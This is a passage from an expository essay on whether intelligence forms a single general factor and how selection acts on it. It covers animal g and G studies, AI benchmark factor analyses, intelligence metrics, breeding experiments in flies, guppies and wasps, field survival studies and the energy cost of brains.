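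The main worry is that some mice do better at everything because of temperament rather than intelligence. Researchers often measure spatial memory by how long a mouse takes to find a hidden platform in a pool. Sauce and Matzel describe an analysis in which memory accounted for only 13 per cent of the differences on such a test, compared with 49 per cent for a tendency to swim along the wall and 19 per cent for passive floating. Still, timidity is unlikely to explain the whole factor in Matzel's mice, since some of their tasks required exploration and another required staying put.

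Banerjee and colleagues tested 22 cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey, on 11 tasks such as reaching around a transparent barrier and tracking a hidden object. Every task correlated positively with a general factor, but the correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.54, so the factor explained 6 to 29 per cent of the variance in each task. The factor correctly predicted which of two monkeys would do better in 64.5 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Simulations without a general factor reached that rate only about 2 per cent of the time.

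Whether a general factor appears can depend on which tasks researchers choose. In *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018) gave 31 pheasant chicks nine tasks and found no significant factor. When they tested every possible set of six tasks, 14 of the 84 sets produced a significant factor, which explained 28 to 35 per cent of the variance. A team that had used only one of those 14 sets would have reported g in pheasants. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* also gives a negative result, since scores on different tasks did not correlate significantly and the first component explained only 20.4 per cent of the variance.

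In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) combined 555 correlations between cognitive abilities from many such studies. The average correlation was 0.185 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they consider relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals. If ten tests all correlated with one another at 0.185, the first principal component would explain 27 per cent of the variance in scores.

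That average probably understates how closely the abilities are related. Animals get distracted, and many tests consist of only a few trials, so luck affects the scores and weakens the correlations between them. If two sittings of the same test correlate at only 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.185 between different tests implies a true correlation of 0.37. Banerjee and colleagues found low reliability in some of their tasks, and van Horik's pheasants performed inconsistently even on two versions of the same task. But if hunger or boldness affects an animal's scores on several tests, it would inflate the correlations, and nobody knows which bias is larger. On this evidence, selection for one ability in a typical mammal or bird may well improve others too, but by much less.

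### From individuals to species

G, the factor for differences between species, looks stronger than g. Robert Deaner and colleagues (2006) combined laboratory results from 24 primate genera and found that a single ranking of the genera correctly predicted which of two would do better in about 85 per cent of comparisons. Simon Reader and colleagues (2011) counted published reports of tool use, innovation, social learning, deception and foraging for hidden food in 62 primate species. One factor explained 65 per cent of the variance in these counts, and it correlated at 0.48 with Deaner's laboratory measure.

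Both studies combined results from many sources. *A Modular Mind?* (Amici, Barney and colleagues, 2012) instead used comparable procedures to test 99 apes and monkeys of seven species. Its 17 tasks covered four kinds of ability: memory, self-control, tracking food as it moved between cups, and choosing the cloth or string with food attached. General differences between species explained 17 per cent of the variance, differences specific to one kind of ability explained another 17 per cent, and the remaining 66 per cent was error. A model with only a general factor did not fit the data.

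The species also ranked differently from one ability to another. Orangutans did best at self-control, while spider monkeys did best with the cloths and strings, beating all four species of great ape. Different experimenters tested different species, which could have created some of these reversals. But when Amici and colleagues analysed only the three monkey species, which one person had tested, the ability-specific differences still explained 13 per cent of the variation. Their result is compatible with a general factor across primates, but such a factor alone cannot explain how the species differed.

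Some researchers believe that G is simply g on a larger scale. *The ten-million-year explosion* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2023) cites a correlation of 0.918 between estimates of the two. This correlation appears only when the analysis is limited to tests on which both individuals and species vary widely. The limit is reasonable, since a test that every animal passes can't correlate with anything, and Burkart and colleagues accepted this argument. But it also means that the figure describes a selected group of tests.

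Even a perfect correlation would not prove that g and G have the same cause. Some dogs run faster than others of their breed because they are healthier, whereas greyhounds outrun dachshunds because they have longer legs. Critics of the scaling-up view suggest that, similarly, g may reflect how many slightly harmful mutations an individual carries, while G reflects differences in brain anatomy. Amici and colleagues add that G could arise without any general ability if the same way of life favours several separate skills. Group living, for example, might favour both coordinating with others and reasoning by analogy, and selection could then raise a species' G by improving each skill separately.

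### From correlation to a scale

People who describe intelligence as a scale may mean that scores on different tasks correlate, that one can rank minds, that the scale has equal units, or that it has no upper end. Factor analysis is evidence for the first claim, but the other three need separate evidence.

Even when test scores are correlated, many pairs of species change order from one test to another, as orangutans and spider monkeys do. An average always produces a ranking, but the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose one species scores 9 on memory and 3 on self-control, and another scores 5 and 6. With equal weights, the first species wins by 6 to 5.5. If self-control counts double, it loses by 5 to 5.7. Under natural selection, an ability's weight is how much it adds to the number of offspring, and these weights differ between a desert and a rainforest.

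A ranking does not provide equal units either. Geologists rank minerals by which ones scratch which, with corundum at 9 and diamond at 10, although diamond is about four times as hard. An IQ score likewise gives a person's position in a population, so nobody can say whether the step from 85 to 100 is the same amount of intelligence as the step from 130 to 145. The breeder's equation does not need an absolute unit because it works with standard deviations, but a claim that humans are ten times as intelligent as chimpanzees does need one.

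Finally, a trait can have a ceiling even if it correlates across tasks, ranks individuals clearly and is measured in equal units. People who are fast over 100 metres are usually fast over 200 and 400, so there is a general factor of sprinting, and speed can be measured in metres per second, which are equal units. Yet no animal has ever run at 50 metres per second. A general factor found among living people or monkeys describes the range they occupy and contains no information about what lies above it.

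### Measuring generality directly

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that does not depend on comparing an individual with a population. It adds up an agent's success in every environment that a computer program could simulate:

Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V

V is the agent's average total reward in an environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each environment has weight 2^−K, so the simplest count most. Suppose there were only three environments, with K equal to 1, 2 and 3. An agent that succeeded only in the simplest would score 0.5, which is more than the 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375 scored by an agent that succeeded only in the other two.

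The measure puts all agents on one scale, but their ranking depends on the programming language. In a language that reversed the three lengths, the same agents would score 0.125 and 0.75. Switching languages provably changes K by no more than a fixed amount, but this limit does little to keep the ranking stable, because short programs have most of the weight. No algorithm can compute K for every environment. The scale has a maximum because V cannot exceed 1. Hutter had already described an ideal agent that would reach it, though no real computer could run that agent.

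Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, separate two things that the phrase "general intelligence" runs together. They plot the proportion of problems that an agent solves, ψ(h), against the problems' difficulty, h. Capability is the area under this curve. Generality measures how close the curve comes to a single step, with success at everything up to some difficulty and failure at everything beyond it. It equals 1/S, where

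S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Ψ is the capability and M is the area under the curve of h × ψ(h).

Suppose that difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One agent solves every problem up to difficulty 5 and none above it, so its capability Ψ is 5, M is 12.5 and S is 0, which makes its generality infinite. Another agent solves half the problems at every level. Its capability is also 5, but M is 25 and S is 5, so its generality is 0.2. The second agent might be a specialist that can solve very hard problems of one type but not even the easiest of another.

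On puzzles that ask for the next letter in a series, two simple programs that looked for arithmetic patterns had high capability but lower generality than most of the 48 people tested. They solved some difficult series but failed on easy ones with a different kind of pattern. Among 496 people who solved mazes, capability and generality were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.03), so more capable people were no more specialised than others.

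Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also offer a reason why selection might favour generality. If all problems are equally common and equally rewarding, an animal with a limited brain does best to solve the easy ones first, whatever their type, and that makes it general. The argument is sound, but problems in nature rarely meet that condition. For a bird that survives the winter on hidden food, remembering the hiding places is worth far more than most easier skills.

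Defining a scale of difficulty is the harder problem. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is easy for a calculator and hard for a person, while the reverse is true of recognising a friend. Researchers can sensibly define difficulty within one kind of puzzle, but they have no agreed way to rank problems by difficulty across everything that animals do. Most of these experiments used only one kind of test each.

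### General factors in AI systems

Researchers have also applied factor analysis to AI systems, using models in place of people and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) in place of mental tests. The general factor is much stronger than in animals. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard from July 2026. For the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.79 and the first component explained 79.4 per cent of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 language models on 10 benchmarks.

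Much of the correlation between AI benchmark scores reflects progress over time. In a group of children aged 5 to 15, vocabulary, arithmetic skill and even shoe size would correlate strongly because all three increase with age. Similarly, newer AI models tend to be better at everything because developers keep adding computing power and data and improving their methods. Release date accounted for half of the variation in Zhu's leading factor. Removing the effect of release date reduced that factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks from 74.5 to about 60 per cent, so a strong general factor remained.

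A single score still misses some differences between models. In Zhu's data, several factors predicted a model's score on a benchmark left out of the analysis better than one factor did, at least with the linear methods that fitted best. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) presents a single capability score that predicts most results well, but it also describes a second component, which another researcher called "Claudiness". Models high on this component are strong at coding but weaker at vision and mathematics, a profile then common among Anthropic's Claude models.

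Krakauer argues that the general factor is breaking up as models specialise. In his data, it explained 92 per cent of the variance in scores on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length appeared. He acknowledges that the later figure comes from only four models, and Zhu's much larger and more recent sample shows little sign of a break-up.

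The choice of tests matters as much for machines as for pheasants. *BenchScope* (2026) reports that the first component explained only 16.5 per cent of the variance within one coding benchmark. The figure is presumably low partly because the analysis used individual programming tasks, on which luck matters more than it does in an average over many tasks. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) explains a more basic limit, which is that benchmarks can reveal only a minimum number of dimensions. Their scores cannot reveal a separate ability that none of them tests, such as dexterity when there are no physical tasks.

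### The case against a single scale

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired magazine, argued in 2017 that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which a person could not do. Kelly is right that there is no neutral way to combine such abilities into one score, but some comparisons don't depend on how much weight each ability gets. If one mind is better than another at every task anyone cares about, it scores higher under any weighting. If it is better at nearly all of them, only an unusual weighting will reverse the result. Humans, for example, are worse than squirrels at finding buried nuts but better at most other problems.

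François Chollet, an AI researcher, objected in 2019 to treating skill as intelligence. In Krakauer's summary, a system can acquire skill from enough training data without any general ability to reason. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. This is a serious objection to treating benchmark scores as measures of intelligence, but it has less force against the mouse experiments, which measured how quickly the animals learned. It is also not really an objection to placing intelligence on a scale, since efficiency can vary by degrees and Chollet himself set out to measure it.

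Yann LeCun, another AI researcher, goes further and says that general intelligence does not exist, because human intelligence is highly specialised. He supports this with a calculation about vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, they can form 2^1,000,000 patterns, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort those patterns into two classes. A brain that stores 10^16 bits can be in at most 2^(10^16) states, so it can sort the patterns in only a tiny fraction of these ways.

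The calculation is correct, but like the no-free-lunch theorems, it mostly counts patternless noise. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in late 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A brain that handles a wide range of structured problems is general in the sense that matters for selection, even if it fails on noise.

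## Breeding experiments and survival in the wild

The most direct way to find out how intelligence affects fitness is to breed animals for it and see what else changes. All the young are raised in the same conditions, so if the selected animals die sooner than unselected ones, food or upbringing can't be the reason. Field studies are much weaker evidence about causes, but they show how clever animals fare in the wild.

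### Flies bred to learn

The biologists Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies to be better learners by selecting them on where they laid their eggs. In each generation they gave the flies two places to lay, one flavoured with orange juice and the other with pineapple. One of the two also contained quinine, which flies find bitter but cannot smell. Three hours later the researchers offered both flavours again without the quinine, and they raised the next generation only from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered the bitter flavour and kept avoiding it therefore left more offspring. The researchers alternated the bitter flavour between generations so that an inborn preference for one flavour would give no lasting advantage.

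Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, bred flies for this ability over 51 generations. The original flies showed no detectable learning in the test. Within two dozen generations, all the selected populations learned clearly, while unselected control populations still did not. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, adds that the control flies could reach similar scores after enough training. The selected flies reached them faster and still avoided the bitter flavour after three hours, whereas the control flies lost most of their preference within an hour.

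Fruit flies can produce a new generation every two weeks, so two dozen generations take about a year. Wild flies evidently carry enough genetic variation to become much better learners very quickly. Since a lack of heritability (h²) does not explain why they haven't done so in nature, the breeder's equation implies that the selection differential (S) there must usually be close to zero.

The improvement carried over to a very different task, which involved no fruit, bitterness or egg-laying. The researchers blew one odour through a tube of flies while shaking it violently, then a second odour without shaking, and then let the flies choose between the two. The selected flies avoided the odour paired with shaking more reliably than the control flies, and remembered it better a day later. Selection on one narrow task had improved learning about unpleasant experiences more widely, although linking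 a smell to shaking falls far short of general intelligence.

Breeding for a test score does not always have this effect. The American psychologist Robert Tryon began breeding rats for success in a maze in the 1920s, and after several generations nearly all of his "maze-bright" rats made fewer errors than his "maze-dull" ones. When Lloyd Searle tried both lines on other tasks in the 1940s, the bright rats did better at some and worse at others, and the lines also differed in fearfulness and in how much food motivated them. *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory* reports that selection changed flies' climbing but not their learning or memory. Selection on a score favours anything that raises it, and learning may be only a small part of that.

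Where learning did improve, the flies became worse at other things. Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, found that larvae from the selected populations competed less well for scarce food than control larvae. The larvae had this disadvantage before they had used the improved ability, because flies choose where to lay their eggs only as adults. The selected flies also had shorter lives.

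A laboratory population is small, so harmful gene variants can become common in it by chance and shorten life for reasons unrelated to learning. The best evidence against this explanation comes from reverse experiments, which select for another trait and then test learning. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that young flies bred for long life learned almost 40 per cent less well than ordinary young flies, though the difference disappeared with age. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports poorer learning in flies that had adapted to poor food as larvae. Chance is unlikely to have produced the same trade-offs whichever trait was selected.

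It is less clear that these trade-offs hold back learning in wild flies. Nepoux, Babin and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster*, crossed 12 inbred lines from a Swiss population in every combination. Genetic differences affected how well the flies learned, but flies with genes for better learning were no worse at growing up on poor food or surviving a bacterial infection. With only 12 lines, a correlation must reach almost 0.6 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate trade-off.

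### Guppies bred for brain size

Alexander Kotrschal's group bred guppies for larger and smaller brains instead of for learning. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, 2015) describes the method. The researchers set up three separate populations of 75 breeding pairs, using descendants of wild fish from a river in Trinidad. Weighing a guppy's brain means killing the fish, so each pair first produced at least two broods. The researchers then dissected the parents, compared each brain's weight with the weight expected for a fish of that length, and added the mother's and father's deviations.

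The researchers bred a large-brained line from the offspring of the 15 pairs with the highest totals and a small-brained line from the offspring of the 15 pairs with the lowest. They repeated this in each generation and never mated full siblings. After two generations, relative brain size was 9 per cent greater in the large-brained lines than in the small-brained lines, and the gap reached nearly 14 per cent in third-generation males. Adult body size did not differ. The researchers estimated the heritability of brain size at about 0.63, so guppies, like flies, have plenty of genetic variation.

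In the first learning test, the researchers hung a card with two symbols at one end of a tank and a card with four at the other. They put food beside the two-symbol card for some females and beside the four-symbol card for others. When the researchers later showed the cards without food, large-brained females were more likely to swim to the correct side.

The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that this showed better learning. They suggested that the small-brained fish might not have eaten during training, and so had nothing to learn from. Alternatively, the large-brained fish might have been hungrier, liked the sight of four symbols, or paid more attention to visual signals. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied that the fish got no food outside the trials and all ate every day, and that large-brained females were no keener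 to eat in a separate test. Untrained fish from the same lines showed no significant preference for either number of symbols.

The reply refutes the suggestion that some fish had not eaten. It is less convincing about preferences, because a non-significant result in one group of fish does not show that they had no preference. Its argument against a difference in attention is that the visual part of the brain was not disproportionately large, but animals can differ in attention without differing in anatomy. The better answer is that the advantage reappeared in tests with other rewards. Male guppies are not very motivated to work for food, so the researchers put females at the end of a maze, and large-brained males learned the route faster.

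In these tests the researchers compared large-brained fish with small-brained fish, not with unselected ones, so the results cannot show whether larger brains made guppies better learners than their ancestors or smaller brains made them worse.

The large-brained fish did not have an advantage in every task. Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020), in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, taught 96 females that food lay under a red disc or a yellow one, then switched the rewarded colour ten times. A fish that learned that the reward keeps switching should adjust faster after each change. Neither large-brained nor small-brained fish did so, and both made more errors as the reversals went on. By this generation of the experiment, the lines differed by about 15 per cent in relative brain size and 12 per cent in number of neurons.

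Within each reversal, large-brained females did learn the new colour faster. They also made more errors on the first trial after a switch, probably because they better remembered which colour had been rewarded two days before and could not yet know that the reward had moved. A somewhat larger brain thus improved learning and memory without producing a new way of solving the problem.

### What the larger brain took away

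Large-brained guppies had fewer offspring and smaller guts. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2015) reports that the guts were 8 per cent smaller in females and 20 per cent smaller in males. The researchers tested whether the fish made up for this by eating more or digesting better. They found no significant difference in the number of food pellets each group ate or in the energy left in the droppings, but the digestion test had only 12 pooled samples and could have missed a modest difference.

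Large-brained females also grew more slowly during their first ten weeks, though large-brained males did not. By two years of age, the lines no longer differed in size. Slow early growth can still matter in the wild, where a young guppy's size strongly affects its chances of surviving and the age at which it can breed.

Kotrschal, Kolm and Penn (2016), in *Selection for brain size impairs innate, but not adaptive immune responses*, swapped single scales between fish from large-brained and small-brained lines and scored the swelling and discolouration over eight days. Small-brained fish rejected this first graft more strongly. The first graft mainly tests innate immunity, the general defences that act before the body has learned to recognise a particular invader. Three weeks later the researchers grafted another scale from the same partner to test adaptive immunity, which builds on earlier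 contact, and the two lines responded equally. Nobody knows whether the weaker innate response of large-brained fish would lead to more deaths from disease.

Large-brained guppies also died younger. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019), in *Large brains, short life*, kept about 60 fish in individual tanks with plenty of food and no predators until they died. Small-brained fish lived for 1,274 days on average and large-brained fish for 1,044. The paper's summary gives the large-brained fish's lives as "22% shorter", but they were 18 per cent shorter; 22 per cent is how much longer the small-brained fish lived. The difference appeared in all three pairs of lines, which would happen one time in eight by chance if each pair were equally likely to go either way. This calls for some caution, because fish of the same line share chance genetic differences as well as brain size.

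A safe tank lacks most of the dangers that a clever fish might avoid, so for the predation experiment Kotrschal's group built six artificial streams with shallow refuges. They put 800 guppies in each stream, divided equally by sex and brain size. Large-brained and small-brained fish survived equally well during a settling-in period. The researchers then added a pike cichlid, which hunts guppies in the wild.

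| Group | Still alive after 13 weeks with the predator |
|---|---|
| Large-brained females | 50.2% |
| Small-brained females | 43.6% |
| Large-brained males | 38.3% |
| Small-brained males | 40.0% |

The difference between the females was statistically significant, but the difference between the males was not. Kotrschal's group suggests that large-brained males gained the same ability to escape but lost the benefit because they are also more colourful, and bright colours attract predators as well as females. This explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody compared large-brained and small-brained males of equal brightness.

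For female guppies, a larger brain was a disadvantage in a safe tank but an advantage when a predator was present. The shorter natural lifespan would hardly matter where predators are common. If predators halved a population every 13 weeks, fewer than one fish in 2,000 would reach 1,044 days. Slow growth and small broods would matter much more, because slow growth affects fish while they are young and small broods affect every female that breeds. None of these experiments counted lifetime offspring with predators present, so it is unknown whether better survival outweighs the smaller broods.

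### Wasps that learned at little cost

Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019), in *What are the costs of learning?*, bred parasitoid wasps for their ability to learn to associate a colour with finding fly pupae. The wasps lay their eggs in the pupae, which their young then eat. After ten generations, the share of correct choices a day after a single lesson had risen from about 62 to 67 per cent. The researchers compared four selected lines with four control lines and found no significant difference in fat reserves, body size, eggs or offspring. The selected wasps had not lost any other kind of memory either, and earlier work had found no difference in brain size.

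The selected wasps died at an estimated 1.22 times the rate of the controls, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.69. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a death rate two-thirds higher as well as with no effect. The selected lines had also improved only modestly, so one would expect only a small increase in the death rate.

A separate test supports the idea that faster learning reduces fitness only slightly. Some lines went 22 generations without selection for learning, while others were selected once every six or seven generations. The lines without selection still learned better than the controls at the end, but their advantage was only about two-thirds as large as that of the occasionally selected lines. If fast learning had greatly reduced fitness, the genes for it should have disappeared sooner. A species may therefore be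 able to gain a little learning ability with almost no loss of fitness, at least when food is plentiful and there is nothing to escape from.

### Selection outside the laboratory

Of the 211 relationships in the 2025 review by Madden and colleagues, described in the first section, 48 significantly favoured better performers and 14 significantly favoured worse ones. If cognition made no difference to fitness, about ten would be significant by chance, five in each direction. Both counts are higher than that, the positive one by far more.

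Selection may therefore favour better performance in some situations and worse performance in others. But some of the significant results may have arisen by chance, because none of the 45 studies had registered its analysis in advance, and a researcher who divides animals by sex, age or weight gets several chances to find one. The scarcity of significant results in larger samples also suggests this. The review also relies heavily on birds, which supplied 153 of the relationships.

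The results depended on the kind of ability tested. Madden and colleagues separated specific abilities, such as learning to tell two shapes apart, from broad ones, such as solving a new problem. After adjusting for sample size and other differences, they estimated a 34 per cent chance of a significant result for a broad ability and about 9 per cent for a specific one. Composite scores meant to capture something like g supplied only 17 relationships and did not differ clearly from either group. The evidence therefore favours broad abilities, but little of it concerns general intelligence itself.

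A broad test may show more effects because it measures more things. An animal opening an unfamiliar box may need memory, self-control and skilled movements. If any of these helps animals survive, scores on the test will be related to survival. Madden and colleagues also suggest that selection acts on whole behaviours, which usually draw on several abilities. If so, a test of one ability would show only part of the effect.

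The chance of a significant result was also much higher for survival (43 per cent) than for reproduction (9 per cent). Intelligence can help an animal survive in many ways, including finding food, avoiding predators and dealing with rivals. Reproduction should be the more direct measure of fitness, but none of the studies recorded it over a lifetime. The best of them counted the young that an animal raised to independence in one year. Many of the species breed for several years, so one year's count is a poor guide to how many young an animal raises in its lifetime.

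Survival alone can also be a misleading measure of selection. *The quick are the dead* (Madden, Langley and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work in which male roundworms bred for better learning about odours survived less well than others but fathered more offspring. A researcher who recorded only deaths would have concluded that selection was against these males.

### Pheasants, lemurs and chickadees

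Slow learners survived better in a study of pheasants that cited the roundworm work as background. Madden's team raised chicks on a farm in Devon and taught them to find mealworms in wells, by position in one year and by colour in the next. The team then reversed the rule, so that the worms were in the wells that had been empty. At ten weeks the birds were moved to an open-topped pen, from which they could fly into the surrounding countryside. Of 154 birds, 78 died within 60 days of release, and foxes probably killed or scavenged most of those 78.

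The survivors had been about 30 per cent slower to learn the reversed rule. The estimated effect was similar in both years, but taken separately, only the first year's was significant. With the original rule, fast learners were more likely to survive among heavy birds, and slow learners among light birds.

A pheasant that sticks to one feeder may be safer than one that keeps trying alternatives, because it meets fewer predators and gets to know the local hiding places. The farm also provided plenty of grain in fixed places, so inflexibility might be useful on a managed farm but perhaps nowhere else. However, birds that learned the reversed rule quickly did not visit more feeders, so this explanation remains a guess.

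The scoring is also a problem, because the researchers measured learning speed as the improvement from a bird's first 15 choices to its last 15. A bird that rose from 30 to 70 per cent correct would count as a faster learner than one that rose from 60 to 80 per cent, even though the second bird made fewer errors throughout. Some of the "slow" survivors may have adjusted almost at once.

Grey mouse lemurs, small nocturnal primates from Madagascar, show the more usual pattern, in which better performers live longer. Fichtel, Henke-von der Malsburg and Kappeler (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to fitness in a wild primate*, caught 198 of them and tested their problem-solving, spatial memory, self-control and understanding of cause and effect. Scores on the four tests did not correlate positively, so there was no sign of a general factor. Even so, among the 147 lemurs that had taken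 at least three tests, those with better average scores lived longer after testing, although no single test significantly predicted survival.

Lemurs that explored more had worse average scores but tended to live longer. Fichtel and colleagues statistically separated the effects of cognition and exploration on survival by comparing animals that explored equally. This is a sensible way to estimate direct selection on cognition, but selection also acts on exploration. If the same genes make a lemur explore more and score worse, selection for exploration will indirectly lower scores. This could cancel out direct selection for higher scores, leaving average performance unchanged from one generation to the next.

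In other species, general cognitive ability does not consistently predict survival or reproductive success. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* reports that, among 143 mice in a South African semi-desert, better problem-solving and self-control were associated with longer survival, but a composite score was not. Fichtel and colleagues cite evidence that female Australian magpies with higher general scores raised more young, but that general scores did not predict reproductive success in spotted bowerbirds or Arabian babblers.

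Food-hiding birds provide a clearer case, because they have an obvious use for spatial memory. Mountain chickadees in the Sierra Nevada of California store large numbers of seeds and depend on them in winter. Vladimir Pravosudov's group put up rings of feeders that read an electronic tag on each bird's leg, with only one feeder opening for each bird. In 2019 Benjamin Sonnenberg, Pravosudov and colleagues reported that young birds which made fewer errors in finding their own feeder were more likely to survive their first winter. This is good evidence of selection for spatial memory, but it doesn't show whether the same birds were better at other kinds of problem.

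Wild populations sometimes show no improvement in learning even where it should be useful. A species spreading into a new region meets unfamiliar food and enemies, which should favour learners. *Introduced Drosophila subobscura populations perform better than native populations* compares invasive fruit flies with flies from their original range. The invasive flies learned no better than the native ones, and they left more eggs in the right place only because they laid more eggs overall.

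### Why breeding experiments and field studies disagree

Breeding experiments mostly find that better learners or larger-brained animals do worse in some other respect, but the significant results from field studies are mostly positive. Both can be right under the optimum model, in which a population at its optimum loses fitness if it becomes more or less intelligent. Breeders push animals beyond their natural level, whereas field studies compare animals within the natural range, where small differences in intelligence may do little harm.

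Laboratory conditions also change the size of the drawbacks and benefits. A guppy in a tank without predators gains nothing from being good at escaping them, so the experiment shows only the drawbacks of its larger brain. Plentiful food can hide drawbacks. Fruit fly larvae from lines bred for better learning competed poorly for scarce food, and a researcher who fed them generously might have missed this.

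Field studies have the opposite weakness, because wild animals differ in health and luck as well as in their genes. Families with large houses often have expensive cars because some families have more money, even though money spent on a house can't be spent on a car. Similarly, a well-fed, healthy animal may have a good memory, a strong immune system and a long life, even if genes for a better memory weaken the immune system. Breeding experiments can reveal that trade-off because the animals all live under the same conditions. In the wild, differences in condition can hide it or even produce a positive correlation.

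The effects reported in the field are also large enough to raise doubt. The studies of pheasants, lemurs and striped mice each had about 150 animals, and at that sample size a correlation must reach 0.16 to be significant. If half the animals survive, as the pheasants did, a correlation of 0.16 means the survivors score 0.16 standard deviations above the original group. With a heritability of 0.5, the average would then rise by 0.08 standard deviations per generation, or a full standard deviation in about 12 generations. Selection that strong cannot have continued in one direction for long. If such a result is not a fluke, either selection changes direction between years and places, or much of the link between ability and survival is not genetic.

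A field study can miss an ability's effect on survival because selection favoured the ability strongly in the past. Once a useful gene variant has spread to every member of a species, researchers have no differences left to compare with survival. For example, every healthy rat can learn to avoid a food that made it sick. A rat without that ability would probably soon poison itself, but a researcher who tested a thousand wild rats would find almost none that lacked it, and so would find no correlation between the ability and survival. To measure the ability's effect, the researcher would have to produce rats that lack it and see how long they live.

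## Comparisons between species

Researchers compare species to test whether a measure of intelligence, usually relative brain size, varies with diet, lifespan, climate or social life. Breeders can follow a population for a few dozen generations, but these comparisons cover millions of years of selection in far more lineages than anyone could breed.

Others count innovations, as Reader's group did for primates. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* (Lefebvre, 2013) describes a collection of more than 2,300 reports of birds doing something new. The best-known example is the blue tits that began opening milk bottles near Southampton in 1921. People report more innovations in species that they watch more, so the researchers correct for how much attention each group has received. After that correction, the crow genus scores over eight standard deviations above the average for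 birds. Species with larger brains innovate more, but relative brain size explains only about 13 per cent of the variation between bird families, and the figures for primates are similar. Comparing brain sizes is therefore only a rough way to compare intelligence.

Related species are not independent evidence. Suppose that ten species of leaf-eating monkey have small brains and ten species of fruit-eating monkey have large ones. If all ten leaf-eaters inherited both traits from one ancestor, the link between leaves and small brains arose only once and could be a coincidence. Researchers therefore include the family tree in their statistical models, so that changes that occurred separately on different branches get the most weight.

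Even after this correction, a correlation does not show which trait caused the other. Fruit might supply the energy for a larger brain, or a larger brain might help an animal find fruit. Isler and van Schaik, in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*, argue that each change makes the other more useful, so comparing living species cannot show which came first. Long life raises the same problem, because a clever animal may survive longer, and an animal likely to survive has more time to benefit from being clever.

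### The energy a brain uses

An adult human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses 20 to 25 per cent of its energy at rest, according to Heldstab, Isler and colleagues (2022), in *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates*. Yet a resting person uses about as much energy as expected for a mammal of that size. In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which holds that the human gut, which also uses a lot of energy, shrank as the brain grew. They supported it with data on 18 species of monkeys and apes, in which larger brains went with smaller guts. A smaller gut is enough for an animal that eats meat and other easily digested food.

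*Energetics and the evolution of human brain size* (Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler, 2011) did not find this pattern in a larger sample of 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. Species with larger brains did not have smaller guts, or less of any other organ that uses a lot of energy. The study subtracted fat from each animal's weight, since a fat animal would otherwise seem to have a small brain for its size.

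They did have less fat, although fat tissue uses little energy. Isler and van Schaik suggest that fat and intelligence are alternative ways of surviving when food is scarce. An animal can live on its fat, which makes it heavier and slower, or it can work out where else to find food.

Some animals do show a trade-off between brain and gut. It appeared in the guppies bred for brain size, and *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* (Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues, 2014) reports it among the cichlid fish of Lake Tanganyika. The trade-off could still explain the difference between humans and other apes, but it isn't a general rule for mammals.

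Isler and van Schaik replaced the expensive tissue hypothesis with a broader one, the expensive brain hypothesis. An animal with a larger brain must either reliably take in more energy or use less for other things such as digestion, movement, growth or reproduction. Among primates, differences in resting energy use account for up to 35 per cent of the variation in relative brain size. Large-brained mammals and birds also breed later and less often than their small-brained relatives. Among species that bear a single well-developed infant, those with larger brains have infants that grow more slowly. Larger brains go with smaller litters in species that bear litters of helpless young.

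Stated this broadly, the hypothesis is almost impossible to refute, because the energy for a larger brain has to come from somewhere. Its specific predictions are more informative. If help with the young frees energy for brain growth, species in which mothers get help should have larger brains. Heldstab and colleagues report that this is true of mammals in which fathers help, but not of those in which only other group members do. They suggest that fathers are more dependable than older siblings, which help less when food is short. This explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

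### Brains that became smaller

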